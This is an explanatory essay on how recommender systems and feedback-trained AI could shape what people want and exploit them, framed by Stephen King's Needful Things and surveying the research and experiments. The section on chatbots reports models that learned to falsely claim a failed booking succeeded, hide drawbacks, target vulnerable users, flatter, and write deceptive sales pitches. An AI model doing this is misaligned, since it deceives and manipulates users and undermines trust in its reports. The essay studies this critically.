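# Manufactured wants and leverage: how predictive algorithms could shape what people desire and use what they buy to coerce them

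## A shopkeeper who knows what everyone wants

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will choose and decides which to show. Online shops, streaming services, social networks and search engines all use them. Some researchers worry that a system that earns money by predicting what people want could earn more by changing what they want, which is called preference shaping. A separate worry is leverage, the power to make someone comply by controlling something they don't want to lose. A seller has leverage if it can switch a product off after the customer has taken it home. A seller that combined the two could create a want and then use the wanted product to make demands. Stephen King described a version of this in a 1991 novel, some years before Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender.

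### The plot

In King's *Needful Things*, a stranger named Leland Gaunt opens a curio shop in Castle Rock, a small town in Maine. Everyone who walks in finds the object they most desire. Brian Rusk, an eleven-year-old, finds a 1956 Sandy Koufax baseball card. Hugh Priest, an alcoholic, finds a fox-tail like the one that flew from his father's car on the best day of his youth. Polly Chalmers gets an amulet that takes away her arthritis pain.

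Nothing in the shop has a price tag. Cedrini, Dagnes and Akdere (2021), in *Stephen King's Needful Things*, describe a price in two parts. The first is a small amount of cash, whatever the customer has in their pocket. The second is a "deed", a prank on somebody else in town. Gaunt chooses the pranks so that the victims blame the wrong people. Brian throws mud on Wilma Jerzyck's clean sheets, and Wilma blames Nettie Cobb. Priest kills Nettie's dog, and Nettie blames Wilma. The two women then kill each other.

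Meanwhile the owners start to fear for their purchases. SuperSummary's study guide to *Needful Things* recounts that Nettie calls in sick to stay home and guard a glass lampshade. Gaunt uses this kind of fear most openly on Polly. She has the amulet on trial, then pays 46 dollars for it and agrees to a prank. According to the guide, Gaunt tells her that her hands will swell up again unless she carries out the prank, and threatens to tell the whole town that she caused her son's death. Towards the end he sells guns to customers who want to protect their treasures, which turn out to be junk, and the townspeople fight one another.

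King told Time's *Needful Things* (2009) that he had written the novel as a satire of the Reagan-era belief that greed and consumerism are good. Most critics read it as a horror novel and disliked it. Hendrix (2013), in *The Great Stephen King Reread*, thinks they were right to dislike it, because character after character finds an item, gets addicted to it, plays a prank and sets off a spiral of violence. King came to suspect that it wasn't a very good book. But the repetition is useful in a thought experiment, because Gaunt applies one procedure to a whole town of different people.

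Cedrini and colleagues take the satire seriously as a picture of market society. Defenders of markets put great weight on exit, meaning that a customer who dislikes the terms can go to another shop. In Castle Rock the purchase itself removes that option, because the buyer has done something in exchange that invites revenge. Every buyer also misjudges how badly the deed will hurt them. Cedrini and colleagues report an objection to this sort of story from the anthropologist Daniel Miller, who argues that people with strong attachments to things often have strong attachments to other people too. The conflict between attachment to goods and attachment to neighbours is far sharper in the novel than in ordinary life.

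### Four steps, with and without magic

Gaunt's method breaks down into four steps. Some of them need a demon and some do not.

| Step | How Gaunt does it | Supernatural? | What software would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a want | Knows each customer's desires on sight | Yes | Infer likely choices from records of past behaviour |
| Create or strengthen the want | Offers an object that takes the shape of a private longing | Yes | Alter tastes over time through what it shows |
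| Make the offer hard to refuse | Asks for no more cash than the customer carries; lulls the customer into a trance | Partly | Fit the item, price, wording and moment to one person |
| Use the object to compel | Threatens to bring Polly's pain back and to spread a story about her son | The amulet is; the blackmail is not | Keep control of the product after the sale, or hold something else the owner fears to lose |

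The Los Angeles Times review *Fiction* (1991) called Gaunt "omniscient", and prediction is his greatest advantage over any machine. The second step, shaping what people want, is less clear. Brian can name the baseball card he wants as soon as Gaunt asks. Other customers, Cedrini and colleagues observe, learn what they want only when Gaunt brings it out. Priest missed his youth before he passed the shop window, but he had no particular wish for a fox-tail. Whether Gaunt found that want or made it seems to depend on how specifically one describes it, and the same difficulty arises in real cases.

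The last step relies a good deal on ordinary psychology. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and Nettie would worry about breakable glass without any spell. The amulet also gives Gaunt continuing control. He can threaten Polly because her relief still depends on him after she has paid.

### How a recommender system works

Software has to begin with the records a platform keeps of clicks, purchases, searches and the seconds a video plays before the user swipes it away. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves reactions to more than half a million videos (*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute). *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deliberate, clear signals, such as survey answers, from impulsive, ambiguous ones, such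 as clicks. Most platforms rely heavily on engagement, meaning whatever users do with an item, because every item shown produces some feedback of this kind.

Next comes a predictive model, which turns the log into a score for each pairing of a person with an item. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, set out the classic version, matrix factorisation, which became dominant during a public contest that Netflix launched in 2006. The model gives each user *u* a list of numbers, pᵤ, and each item *i* a list of the same length, qᵢ, typically between 20 and 100 numbers long. The predicted score is

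s(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ

which means: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Take an invented case with only two numbers, which happen to track "handmade" and "cheap". A shopper has (0.9, 0.2). A clay mug with (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a plastic mug with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the clay mug goes higher on the page. Nobody tells the software what the numbers stand for. The training procedure looks for whatever values best reproduce the log, and "handmade" is a label that a human might add afterwards. Current systems use neural networks to compute the lists from richer data, but they still match people to items by closeness.

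Moehring and colleagues describe how platforms typically turn scores into a ranked page. The platform removes items that break its rules, makes a rough selection from a pool that can run to billions, scores each candidate carefully, and reshuffles the order to avoid monotony. The score is often a weighted sum of several predictions, such as the chance of a click, a comment or a purchase. People at the company choose what counts toward it. Until 2012, for example, YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click, and creators responded with clickbait thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time.

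Finally, the user reacts, and the reaction becomes new training data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this as a repeating cycle in which the system scores the items, shows the top few, lets the user choose from them or go elsewhere, and retrains. Working systems retrain almost continuously; *DIET* (2026) describes recommenders that train on a growing log and carry over their settings from earlier rounds. Past recommendations therefore help produce the data the system later uses to infer what people like.

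De Pasquale and colleagues add the person to the picture with one more equation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's internal state at time *t*, including their tastes, and yₜ is what the system showed them. The function *f* determines the user's next state from these two. If showing an item has no effect on taste, *f* does not depend on yₜ, and the recommender only discovers preferences. Otherwise, every recommendation is also a small intervention. The equation does not specify the size of that effect.

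None of this comes close to Gaunt's omniscience. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts that the system recommends, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. These rates are only a rough measure of predictive accuracy, since a model that gives posts a 1% chance of engagement is predicting well if users engage with one in a hundred of them. Still, they are far lower than in a shop where every visitor finds their heart's desire. These systems are powerful in the aggregate, because a slight edge adds up across millions of people.

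### Reinforcement learning and the time horizon

A model that predicts clicks learns from past records, while reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. The software observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. In a recommender, the situation is the user's history, the action is the set of items on the screen, and the reward might be a click, a purchase or a return visit the next day.

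Engineers have to decide how far ahead to count. The usual target is a sum of rewards over successive visits:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0, only the first reward counts, so the system is myopic and maximises the immediate response. When γ is close to 1, the system is long-horizon and maximises the total response over many interactions.

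*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) gives an example from advertising. Clickbait is more likely to get a click now, but it makes users like the platform's ads less, so they click less often later. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a clickbait ad has a 30% chance of a click today and lowers the chance to 5% on each of the next nine visits, while an honest ad has a 20% chance on every visit. The myopic system shows the clickbait because 30% is higher than 20%. Over ten visits, counting each equally, the clickbait brings in 0.75 expected clicks and the honest ad 2.0, so the long-horizon system shows the honest ad.

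In this example, the longer horizon is better for the user. But because the sum counts clicks, it would also reward a system for turning someone into a person who clicks more. Moehring and colleagues urge platforms to pursue long-term user value, by which they mean people's considered preferences and aspirations. Total engagement over a year is a different target, although it is also long-term.

De Pasquale and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning remains largely experimental in recommenders and that few production systems use it. Researchers have been working on it for years. Zou, Xia and colleagues applied it to long-run engagement in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), and *PrefRec* (2022) replaced hand-written rewards with a reward function learned from comparisons between users' past behaviours. But data on long-term outcomes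 are sparse and arrive late, and it is hard to trace a customer's loyalty in December to one item on a screen in March. Companies can also pursue long-term outcomes without reinforcement learning. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's key metrics are retention and time spent. A team that tests design changes and keeps the ones that raise retention is doing by hand roughly what a long-horizon algorithm would do automatically.

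### Belief, preference and option

When some influence changes what a person buys, it may have worked on a belief, on a preference or on the options within reach.

A woman wants to stay dry on her walks. She reads on a shop's website that a jacket is waterproof, and she buys it. The website has changed what she believes but not her wish to stay dry, and if the jacket leaks she will want her money back.

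A man who has never cared about trainers watches videos about limited editions every evening for two months and comes to want a pair. His preference has changed, though he may have learned nothing false.

Someone shopping for a kettle buys the £40 model because the shop has moved the £15 one to the sixth page of results. She would still prefer the £15 one if she saw it. The shop has changed her options, which is the most direct effect of any ranking.

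A rough test is to ask what would change the buyer's mind. Accurate information would do so for the jacket and a full view of the shelf would for the kettle, but neither would for the trainers. Real cases are often mixed. The two months of videos probably changed the man's beliefs as well as his wants, by teaching him that other people admire such shoes.

Gaunt works largely by changing what people believe about his goods. Once the illusion lifts and the owners see junk, most of their desire for it disappears. Polly's case is different because she had always wanted relief for her hands, and the amulet really does ease them. Gaunt has a hold over her because only he can supply it, which means he controls one of her options.

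A sales log records the jacket, the trainers and the kettle in the same way, as items shown and bought, and the next round of training treats each purchase as evidence of what the customer likes. A missing click is also ambiguous, because the customer may have disliked the item or never been shown it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem exposure bias, since people can respond only to items they have seen.

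## Predicting a preference and shaping it

A shop earns the same money from a sale whether the customer already had a taste for the product or acquired it from the shop's recommendations. If the new taste leads to more sales than the old one, training that rewards sales will favour recommendations that create it, even if nobody at the company intends this. The argument is simple enough to check on paper, and over the past six years researchers have also turned it into definitions, a theorem and a series of simulations.

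### From casual buyer to collector

A hypothetical online shop sells model trains, among other things, and earns £4 a week from a casual buyer. It could instead fill her page with starter items, such as cheap wagons and short lengths of track, and earn only £1 a week from her. After three weeks of starter items, though, she has become a collector, and the shop earns £10 a week from her.

| Total earned by the end of week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
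|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | £4 | £8 | £12 | £16 | £20 | £24 |
| Starter items first | £1 | £2 | £3 | £13 | £23 | £33 |

Over H weeks, the ordinary page earns 4H. Starter items earn 3 + 10(H − 3), or 10H − 27, as long as H is at least 3. The two are equal at H = 4.5, so a system that counts four weeks of revenue leaves the buyer as she is, while a system that counts five turns her into a collector and earns 23 instead of 20. If the system uses a weekly discount factor γ with no end date, shaping earns more when γ³ exceeds one third, or γ is above about 0.69.

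During training, some customers happen to see starter items for three weeks in a row and later spend more, so the training procedure makes that sequence more likely. This requires only a statistical link between the sequence and later revenue. The reward has no term for collectors, and the software needs no concept of a hobby.

The example assumes every buyer converts. Suppose only some do, and the rest go back to spending £4. The starter weeks cost the shop £9 per buyer in lost sales, and each convert then spends an extra £6 a week. Over a year, the shop comes out ahead if just over 3% of buyers convert. But if the unconverted get bored and leave for good, about 42% must convert. The strength of the incentive therefore depends heavily on whether customers can leave, and Leland Gaunt's customers could not.

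### Rewards that change with the person

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The fixed reward function is a poor fit for the model-train buyer, who scores the same wagon differently in week one and week five. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced it with a whole family of reward functions. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP:

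M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of possible "cognitive states" of the person. Each one, θ, covers whatever affects how the person evaluates things.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

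In the shop, θ is either "casual" or "collector", the actions are the two kinds of page, and the state records the number of starter weeks so far. T is important because the system's action partly determines the next θ. A cognitive state can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the formalism on its own does not distinguish a changed taste from a false belief about a waterproof jacket.

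Someone still has to choose which θ does the scoring. The choice closest to current practice is the real-time reward objective, which adds up each step as judged by the person at that step:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this sum, since every click comes from the user as they are at that moment. They use the example of a man called Bob to show how this can reward a system for changing what a user wants. The system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and as a believer he scores the next one at +100. If the system stops, he reverts to his natural state. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so for any horizon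 longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the sum is to show Bob conspiracy theories for ever.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system influenced Bob by comparing him with a baseline, which is how his cognitive state would have evolved if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's cognitive state evolve differently from that baseline. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and no way back from the second state to the first. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, the real-time objective creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough, because the higher reward eventually makes up for any finite initial loss. The shop fits these conditions, since £10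 is more than £4. Real customers do abandon hobbies, however, and including a way back would shrink the gain.

### Whose judgement counts

The shop may not have harmed its customer, since as a collector she enjoys the trains. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because in his natural state he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while as a believer he wants it always to show them, even if he loses the belief. The revenue figures don't show whether the shop's case is ambiguous too. If the casual buyer would regard a collector's spending as a waste and the collector would not, the two disagree about the best policy. If both think the hobby is worth having, there may be no conflict.

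The numbers also don't show whether the influence is desirable. The −100 and +100 in the conspiracy theory example could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many parents would defend those lessons. Carroll and colleagues make this point with alternative stories for their own example, some of which make the influence look desirable. Judging everything by the person's original tastes doesn't solve the problem, because it would block changes that people come to value for good reasons. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each.

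Later work has taken up the problem but has not resolved it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the idea from recommenders to AI systems in general. It reports an argument by Kanwal and Tran (2026) that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, should be understood as regulating how those systems affect the evolution of human preferences. This makes the ambiguity central to the field, since a regulator would also need some view of which changes are acceptable.

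### A simulated population

Training may not find the policy that is best in theory. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulation, preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and an item produces more engagement the closer it is to the user's preference. All the users start out near 130 degrees. At each step, a user sees a selection of items and picks one, usually a good match.

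The users' tastes then move a little. The researchers borrowed a model from economics in which people drift towards "convenient" preferences, ones they expect the available items to satisfy, while giving some weight to the preferences they already have. The researchers also made users choose less randomly in certain regions of the circle. A recommender gets more engagement from users in those regions, so it can increase engagement by moving users there.

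The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one. The long-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences into one small region, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers then gave the items users chose three scores, based on the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random, which stands in for natural change.

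| Total score of the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Lengthening the horizon raised engagement by almost a third, from 5.71 to 7.49, but lowered the score under initial preferences from 1.99 to −0.08. Judged by the preferences users started with, what they now chose was worth almost nothing. A company that tracked only engagement would have considered the change a clear success.

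The penalised versions come from a change to the reward. In place of engagement alone, the researchers trained on

engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

with equal weights. A recommender can score well on all three only by offering things that the user would also have liked without its influence. The penalised long-horizon system scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 under initial preferences. It was bound to do well on the sum of the three, since that was what it was trained to maximise. The more useful figure is the price, which was about 30% of the engagement that the unpenalised system had achieved. That left it below even the plain myopic recommender, so a company would have a commercial reason to refuse. Oddly, the penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement. The researchers describe that system's behaviour as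 somewhat arbitrary, because it pursues the new target only one step at a time.

A real platform could not compute these scores directly, because it can observe users' clicks but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate preferences from the simulated users' past choices. Its estimates ranked the unpenalised and penalised long-horizon recommenders in the right order but overrated the unpenalised one, giving it a score of 1.28 under initial preferences when the true value was −0.08. An auditor using this tool would have identified the worse system but underestimated how far it had shifted users' preferences.

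The researchers say they chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have this property. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a system that acts on the incentive when it exists. The result also depends on users adapting readily to what they see. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing tastes. Under some conditions, recommendations have no direct long-run effect on these users' opinions. Field evidence is needed to determine which kind of user is more realistic, since a simulation can only assume one.

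### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named this behaviour "user tampering". It occurs when a recommender changes a user's opinions or interests as part of a policy for getting more engagement later. Tampering is *learnable* if recommendations can affect the user's hidden interests and a change in those interests would raise the later reward. A system *exploits* tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. Nobody can make this comparison for a commercial recommender, because it would have to be retrained in that other world.

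Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news service that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Drawing loosely on research about social media, they assumed that showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side makes that user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

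With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they now liked much more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whose tastes it could not change in the simulation. The pattern also held for user profiles that had not appeared in training.

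This is the collector example with politics in place of trains, including the unprofitable weeks at the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained system with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. Surprisingly, the crude rule earned a similar total. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy although a harmless one was nearly as good. The result could also be reassuring. If tampering gains so little, a company could stop doing it and lose almost nothing, compared with the 30% loss in the 2022 simulation. Both figures come from simulations, so we can't infer from them how much a real platform would lose.

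### Short-sighted systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that keeping recommenders myopic is a fragile remedy for the incentive that long horizons may create. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm changes the data it later receives. A system that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The second can happen because unpredictable users leave or because users' interests change.

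Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and *hidden* if the system would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. A myopic system has no use for future gains, so myopia ought to hide the incentive to change users. To test whether it does, they had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self:

| Reward now | Defect now | Cooperate now |
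|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but a program that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With the discount factor γ set to 0, a learner should value only the current round and therefore defect, as the basic learning algorithm did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic and the reward had not changed. Yet with large populations, cooperation often took over, because learners that happened to cooperate raised their own later rewards and so had better scores when the copying took place. One method, Q-learning, failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer loop,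 because its estimate of the benefit of cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated last time.

Krueger and colleagues also tried the outer loop on a toy news recommender. It made the system more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. Some change was inevitable because they had built the environment so that showing a topic always increases interest in it. The outer loop added to that change, but only among recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate. As a countermeasure, they kept moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

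A company that tests design changes and keeps the ones that raise retention is running its own outer loop. If one version of a myopic recommender happens to turn casual buyers into collectors, the company will tend to keep that version.

Feedback can also shift preferences when the system has no incentive to shift them. Imagine a listener who is 52% likely to play a jazz track and 48% likely to play a folk track. A myopic system, which considers only her next choice, recommends jazz. If each jazz track makes her slightly fonder of jazz, the next prediction favours jazz more strongly, and after a few months she has a clear preference for it. This helps explain why the myopic recommender in the 2022 simulation also shifted its users' preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which a system that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short,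 fast videos and so may reduce people's appetite for anything long.

Exposure bias can create a similar loop entirely inside the software. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports on a field experiment, describes how a recommender that rarely shows a category learns too little about it to start showing it more often. Temporarily promoting the category can have a lasting effect if the system learns from users' reactions. The feed then changes because the system's estimate has changed. The user's taste may have stayed the same, though an outside observer could easily conclude that the system had shaped it.

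A short horizon can even create the incentive, as with the clickbait ads described earlier. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use such cases to reconcile earlier researchers' conflicting views on whether horizons should be short or long. Lengthening the horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow ones time to increase the system's reward, but it also makes the system account for later losses. Which effect is stronger depends on the case. Myopia also doesn't actively protect people's preferences. As Krueger and colleagues point out, having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them.

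### Chatbots trained on approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing items, a language model writes its own. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when such a model is trained on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

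Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to give honest reports of the error a thumbs-down, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation was designed so that those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

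In a setting modelled on therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and encouraged their habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the model-train shop, a 2% conversion rate would not cover the cost of showing starter items to everyone. If a system can predict who will convert, the shop pays to show the items only to those people, and even a tiny minority is worth pursuing.

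Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained models and the original. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then did more to talk users out of booking.

The experiment is weaker evidence of preference shaping than it may seem. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users ended up with a false belief rather than a new want. Only the smoking case comes close to creating a want. The conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. They didn't test real users, partly because such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically.

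About five months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April update that made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal's influence. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the new model slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch it because of good results in trials with users.

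*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and sets out OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible remedy for flattery, but it also starts to reward a system for changing what users want, unless the measure of satisfaction distinguishes a well-served user from a changed one. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction and learns that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging, so she ends up eating badly but sincerely content.

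In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches for real Amazon products, with another model playing the customers. They report a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but their detailed results show that the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The sales effect carried over to people, who preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. A misleading pitch changes what buyers believe about a product, but the experiment did not test whether it also changed their tastes.

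*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a company's aims gradually become its users' own wishes over a long series of conversations. The paper argues for this risk but does not measure it. The closest thing to large-scale data comes from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes also helped the team select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

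Each version of Meta's model trained on single replies, so it was strictly myopic. The company then compared versions on a week of user behaviour and built on the results. This is roughly the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues had warned about. Whether it changed what anyone wanted is unknown, because the trials measured how much people chatted, not what they came to prefer.

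## Whether recommenders in use change what people want

A sales log looks the same whether a recommendation revealed an old want, created a new one or put one product at the top of the page. Researchers call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the same data and more data of that kind will not show which is right. The simulations in which recommenders shifted users' tastes avoid this problem because the researchers specify the preferences themselves. Studies of real people have to measure wants separately from clicks.

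### How to tell an old want from a new one

A decisive study would start with goods that the system was equally likely to recommend to a given person. Researchers would ask how much the person wanted each one, then randomly assign the goods to three groups. The platform would hide the first group, give the person one thorough look at each item in the second, and promote the third for months. A few months after the promotion stopped, an unrelated research firm would show the person all the goods side by side and offer a choice of one of them or cash. The table shows the expected demand for each group at that point.

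| What recommendations mainly do | Hidden goods | Goods seen once, thoroughly | Goods promoted for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make goods visible | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Reveal old wants | Baseline | Higher | Equally high |
| Create new wants | Baseline | Baseline | Higher |

Random sorting matters because recommenders show people what they already seem to like, so keen runners see more running shoes even if the recommendations don't change what they want. The delay rules out a passing mood, and moving the choice off the platform removes the effect of ranking. A remaining weakness is that a taste people are slow to discover would count as a new want in the table. One look may be enough to reveal a taste for a shoe, but people may need a dozen evenings to find out that they like opera. Each experiment below has some parts of this design, but none has all of them.

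### Predicted ratings as anchors

Many recommenders display a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, next to an item the user hasn't tried. This number can act as an anchor, pulling the user's own rating towards it. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their old rating. When the researchers displayed a "prediction" one point above or below the old rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction. But these people had seen the films some time before, and the number might have influenced them only because they didn't remember the films well.

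In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) removed the role of memory by having people rate things they had just seen. In their first experiment, 206 people in seven groups watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Beforehand, the researchers showed one group a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and showed another group a made-up prediction of 1.5. The high-prediction group gave an average rating of 3.48 and the low-prediction group 2.78, while a group that saw no prediction averaged 3.22. The gap of 0.70 between the high and low groups is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a medium-to-large effect by psychology's usual conventions.

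Showing the number after the episode produced much the same result, 3.43 against 2.88. Since people had already watched the episode, the number probably changed the answers they gave more than their enjoyment. But they weren't just copying the nearest number, because the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers described the system as an early test version.

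The team then built a working recommender and tested it on 197 new participants, raising or lowering its real predictions by 1.5 stars. Relative to the real predictions, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.52 of a star. Showing the real prediction had no detectable effect compared with showing none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars. Each star of shift moved the ratings by about 0.35 of a star. At that rate, a recommender that overestimates someone's liking by a full star will appear to be off by only about two-thirds of a star, because its prediction raises the user's rating, which the system then trains on.

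Anchors also affect what people say they would pay. In the same team's *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), participants said what they would pay for digital songs shown with random star ratings, which they believed were predictions of their own taste. In the first experiment, each extra star raised the price by 12% to 17%, according to the researchers' own account (reposted by Low, 2018), or by 10% to 15%, according to a summary from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, where one of them teaches. The effect appeared again when the team added deliberate errors to real recommendations. It persisted even when participants had to listen to the song immediately before naming a price, so not knowing the song can't be the whole explanation.

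This is good evidence that a displayed prediction changes the value people state. It is much weaker evidence that it changes what they want, because the experiments recorded judgements made soon after people saw the number, not whether they wanted another episode a month later. The researchers seem to have moved towards the more modest interpretation. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats the shifted rating as a distorted measure of the user's preferences and proposes an algorithm to correct it, which makes sense only if the user has an underlying preference that the displayed prediction leaves mostly unchanged.

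### Visibility and belief on a film site

The experiment that came closest to the study in the table ran on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not host them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) took the site's top 750 recommendations for each user and randomly divided them into three groups with similar predicted liking. For six months, the site recommended films from only the first group. The researchers also asked users how much they expected to like films from the first and second groups, so users saw titles from the second group without having them recommended. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the survey.

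More than 1,000 users took part. They watched about 12 of every 1,000 films that were neither surveyed nor recommended, 14 of every 1,000 that appeared only in surveys, and 30 of every 1,000 that were recommended. Visibility therefore seems to account for only 2 of the 18 extra films watched per 1,000 recommended. Its true share is probably larger, because a survey question makes a film less visible than a recommendation on the site does.

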